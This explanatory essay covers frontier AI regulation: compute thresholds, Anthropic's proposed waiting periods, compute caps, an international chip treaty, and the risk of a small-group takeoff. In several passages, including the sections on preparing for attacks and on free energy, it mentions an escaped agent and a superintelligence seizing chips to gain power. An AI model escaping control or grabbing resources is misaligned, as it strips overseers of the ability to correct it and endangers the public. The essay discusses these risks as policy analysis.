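Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for deciding which AI developers to watch. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Its developer must then assess the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can also apply them to a model that used less compute if it seems just as capable.

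California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill before it passed.

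New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). On November 18, California recommended stronger legislation, with security standards, continuing oversight and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would turn much of the state approach into federal law and add an emergency power to shut systems down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz worries that it would permanently override state laws while leaving enforcement to one Commerce Department official, who might not be interested in enforcing it. Congress had passed no new AI safety law by early December.

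All these laws target large developers, and SB 53's strictest duties apply only to those with enough revenue. Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it could train an enormous model without falling under those duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes covering models above 10^25 FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. With Nvidia's $5 billion investment, Safe Superintelligence could exceed the spending threshold. Recursive, whose cloud contract is worth $410 million over several years, would probably stay below it.

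### Amodei's plan for the largest companies

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for a federal law that would cover only frontier companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they report serious incidents.
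- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching improvements in safety.

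The power to block a company's internal use of its models matters most against a fast takeoff inside that company. In Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), a columnist suggests slowing only the release of models, as drug regulators do with medicines. That would protect customers, but a company could still use its unreleased models to build better ones.

The waiting period targets this loop directly, and it would slow the loop more as progress sped up. A company would have to do its research with AI that was at least 60 days old. This AI would be two months behind the company's best model at the normal pace of progress, but 20 months of normal progress behind at ten times that pace.

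Outside evaluators could catch a company that skipped its safety tests or hid a dangerous result. But companies still largely decide what outsiders may see, as Mother Jones points out. Anthropic has promised to give six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the companies' evaluators have received less access than the promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also fears that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

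Anthropic's earlier framework is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. According to The Decoder, it would require evaluators with no financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning them. This would make evaluators more like bank examiners, whom banks can't dismiss.

None of the five principles does much to prevent gradual disempowerment. Every model could pass its tests and every company could obey the law while businesses and governments together came to need people less and less.

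### How much time would the measures buy?

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei calls the six weeks substantial because the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

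The AI Futures Project used its mathematical model to estimate what such delays achieve. The first three rows come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait throughout a takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
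| A 60–90-day wait throughout a takeoff | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on the share of compute used for making AI more capable | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

Anthropic can lose much of its lead in a six-week postponement that barely slows AI down, because the company postponed one training run but continued its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the slowdown. The figures for the 60–90-day wait are medians of wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

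The compute cap is much stricter. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that by about three-quarters. Under the Greenblatt formula that Tadepalli used, progress would fall by about half if research labor stayed the same, and further if the company's AI researchers also had to run on the reduced share. Companies would regularly disclose how they divided their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures.

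Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting.

Both the cap and the waiting period depend on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research. A company has a strong reason to classify ambiguous projects as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

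Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had postponed a pretraining run by more than a month. The delay is probably real, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risks, but only Anthropic decides when it ends.

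Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A capability threshold could cover an efficient new method that uses few chips, which a compute cap would miss. But a regulator can count chips before training starts, while it can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists and someone submits it for testing. Amodei hasn't proposed specific thresholds.

### The "regulatory capture" objection

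David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that businesses making many small, specialized models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, telling Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. If Congress kept those exemptions, the small businesses Sacks referred to would pay little.

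The objection still has some force, because a start-up that grew into a serious competitor would eventually cross the threshold and have to meet rules that established companies had helped to write. But the exemption that best answers Sacks also exempts the small group in Byrnes's story. To cover that group, Congress would have to regulate many harmless businesses too, or find some other way to identify the group.

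Other critics consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before each new step.

### Can one country slow down by itself?

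In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter didn't call for an immediate slowdown. It had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic by the time Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

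Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to it.

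The United States may be able to slow AI development without losing all of its lead, because Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to copy.

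*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that slower development would leave Chinese companies with weaker models and methods to steal. It would also slow down small groups that copy or download models, but not a group working on a different method.

Diplomacy has produced little that is binding. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could stop an accident from turning into a war but wouldn't limit what either country builds. American companies signed a voluntary accord in September. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact under which humans always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. The pact would still need definitions and some way to check compliance.

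China also suspects that American calls for a slowdown are meant to keep it behind, according to Observer. Amodei's plan doesn't make that suspicion easier to dispel, because he wants to cooperate with China on safety and also strictly limit its access to chips. Each part has a purpose, but Chinese officials could reasonably see the chip limits as evidence of the motive behind the offer to cooperate.

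The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale, because the plan needs leaders to put aside politics and greed. If they agreed, their governments would have relatively few large data centers to inspect. The plan would therefore work much better against large developers than against a dozen people with ordinary chips.

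### Limiting chips and research

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is also meant to cover smaller projects. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and accept monitoring. Such a cluster costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the rule would affect few individuals. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

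A cluster of 16 H100s at full speed could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, half the amount at which the ban begins. Inspectors could ignore most small clusters, provided nobody secretly combined several. The treaty's limits are much lower than those in current law, as this comparison with Byrnes's estimate for human-level AI shows.

| Rule | Where it starts | Compared with Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
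|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 5,000 times as much |
| EU AI Act and Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP | 500 times as much |
| The treaty's ban | 10^24 FLOP | 50 times as much |
| The treaty's monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | Half as much |

Byrnes's training run would therefore need monitoring under the treaty. But the group could do it on ten H100s, too few to require registration, so nobody could see that it was breaking the rule. It might also use gaming chips, and a government that tried to register all of those would have to watch millions of ordinary households.

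Chip limits also do little to stop people from inventing new methods, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog needed no more than eight H100s. The treaty would therefore restrict research too, including work on more efficient AI training, because better methods would otherwise keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

*Foom & Doom 1* gives two reasons to doubt that research restrictions would work. The researchers most likely to find the new method experiment with tiny models and publish their code and papers online. Byrnes also thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this research that discussing regulation is a waste of time. He adds that campaigns against language models can help researchers who want to replace them. Those researchers can say that they dislike language models too, and sincerely describe their work as making AI more robust or easier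 to understand.

Under the treaty, governments would act before anyone makes the discovery. Byrnes's figure of tens of thousands of actors applies after the new method is known, when anyone with a few chips could copy it. Probably far fewer people could invent it. Many of those with serious funding work at a few dozen known start-ups, which governments could regulate far more easily than every student with a gaming computer. Investors would also be less willing to give $1 billion to a company whose main project was illegal.

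One precedent for controlling dangerous knowledge is American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out independently. But a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. The AI Byrnes describes would need only common chips once someone knew the method, so a single leak could undo years of enforcement.

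A research ban would also have to identify dangerous work early, because rules that covered only obviously powerful methods would come too late. Covering every new learning method, however, would restrict a large part of computer science, including medical and scientific uses. The treaty could still delay a small-group breakthrough or make one less likely, but it probably couldn't rule one out for decades.

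### Guarding methods and preparing for attacks

Large developers can make their discoveries harder to copy by improving security. If automated research at a large company finds a method that cuts the cost of training a hundredfold, thieves could pass it to thousands of people. Better security would delay this. It would also stop a rival government from getting the leading developer's methods as soon as they were discovered. It wouldn't help if a small group discovered the method by itself.

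Governments can also prepare for attacks they fail to prevent. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption. For example, repairing vulnerable software protects a hospital against both a criminal with a downloaded model and a frontier company's escaped agent.

Such preparations work best against AI whose abilities people can roughly anticipate. Defenders can repair software before an attacker exploits it, but they can't easily prepare for weapons that only a superintelligence could invent. This makes preparation more useful against gradual spread than against a takeoff that lasts two weeks.

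### Where one safeguard weakens another

A pause for large developers could help whoever is working on a different method. Suppose governments froze the largest training runs but allowed research to continue. If the compute needed to match the frontier at the time of the freeze fell between threefold and tenfold a year, a group with eight H100s would reach that level in roughly four to seven years. Progress might slow if the largest companies also stopped looking for better methods, but researchers and investors could move to start-ups whose approach the rules didn't cover. A long pause would therefore need research limits like those MIRI proposes, or at least close attention to those start-ups.

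A merger of the leading projects would remove some of the pressure to race. It would also help in one respect with Byrnes's scenario, because he thinks a takeoff based on the new method could slow down only if a single group or consortium was far ahead, kept its method secret and spent its lead on safety tests. Even then, he expects the delay to be months, not years. But a merger would concentrate power, which is Forethought's main objection to it.

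Secrecy causes a similar problem. If the discoverers of the new method Byrnes describes told nobody, outsiders couldn't assess the danger and few people could work on making it safe, but if word got out, many groups could build it before anyone had made it safe. For large developers, Larsen and Dean's audited compute figures would partly solve this by showing how much compute went into making AI more capable without revealing the methods. But the figures for a group with ten chips would look ordinary.

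Publishing a model's parameters lets universities, small companies and poorer countries use AI without depending on a few American firms, and it makes it harder for one company to control everyone's access. But it also lets attackers remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and protect the public from models capable of a catastrophe. A government could block only the most dangerous releases, but some people would then have to give up abilities that the leading companies kept.

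Byrnes doesn't think mandatory openness would prevent a single AI from gaining overwhelming power. Openness would give more developers the method, which would make the takeoff faster. A group with a few chips could also keep its last improvement to itself, and the first AI to seize more chips could use them to get further ahead.

Slowing a fast takeoff could bring on gradual disempowerment sooner. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute away from capabilities research raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Fist and colleagues want any slowdown of risky research to speed up the use of existing AI. People would get more benefit from the AI they already had, and companies would lose less money. But businesses might replace workers sooner, before governments had found other ways to preserve people's influence.

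### What would help on both pathways?

Alignment research could help whether superintelligence came from a large company, a government or a small group. But a method that only works on language models might be useless for a different kind of AI. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If he's right about this, the field has put too little effort into preparing for other kinds of AI, even if his own scenario is unlikely.

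He wants researchers to develop alignment methods and safe testing procedures while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant. They can start by studying brains, which he expects the new AI to resemble. They shouldn't count on the AI to help, because he thinks that by the time it was good enough at alignment research, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than making it safe.

Testing would also have to change for AI that keeps learning. A system might fail a dangerous task during a test and learn to do it a week later. Large developers will face the same problem if their models start learning continuously, so better ways of testing and containing such systems would help on both pathways.

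Rules against concentrating power are also useful more widely. Fist and colleagues would reject any new regulatory system that someone could easily misuse, for example to give a few companies more power. A law that divided authority over emergency shutdowns among several institutions would make it harder for a president to seize control of AI. It would also slow their response to a takeoff, unless the institutions had agreed beforehand when to act.

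Governments and companies could also leave fewer resources for a hostile AI to take. Christiano uses "free energy" to mean unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly protected chips and people who haven't been taught to recognize manipulation. He suggests that aligned AI could use up or secure these opportunities before a misaligned AI appeared. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough, because a much smarter AI would find opportunities that weaker systems couldn't see. Better security for idle chips would still help, since a superintelligence confined to ten chips would have a harder time than one that could quickly take over a million.
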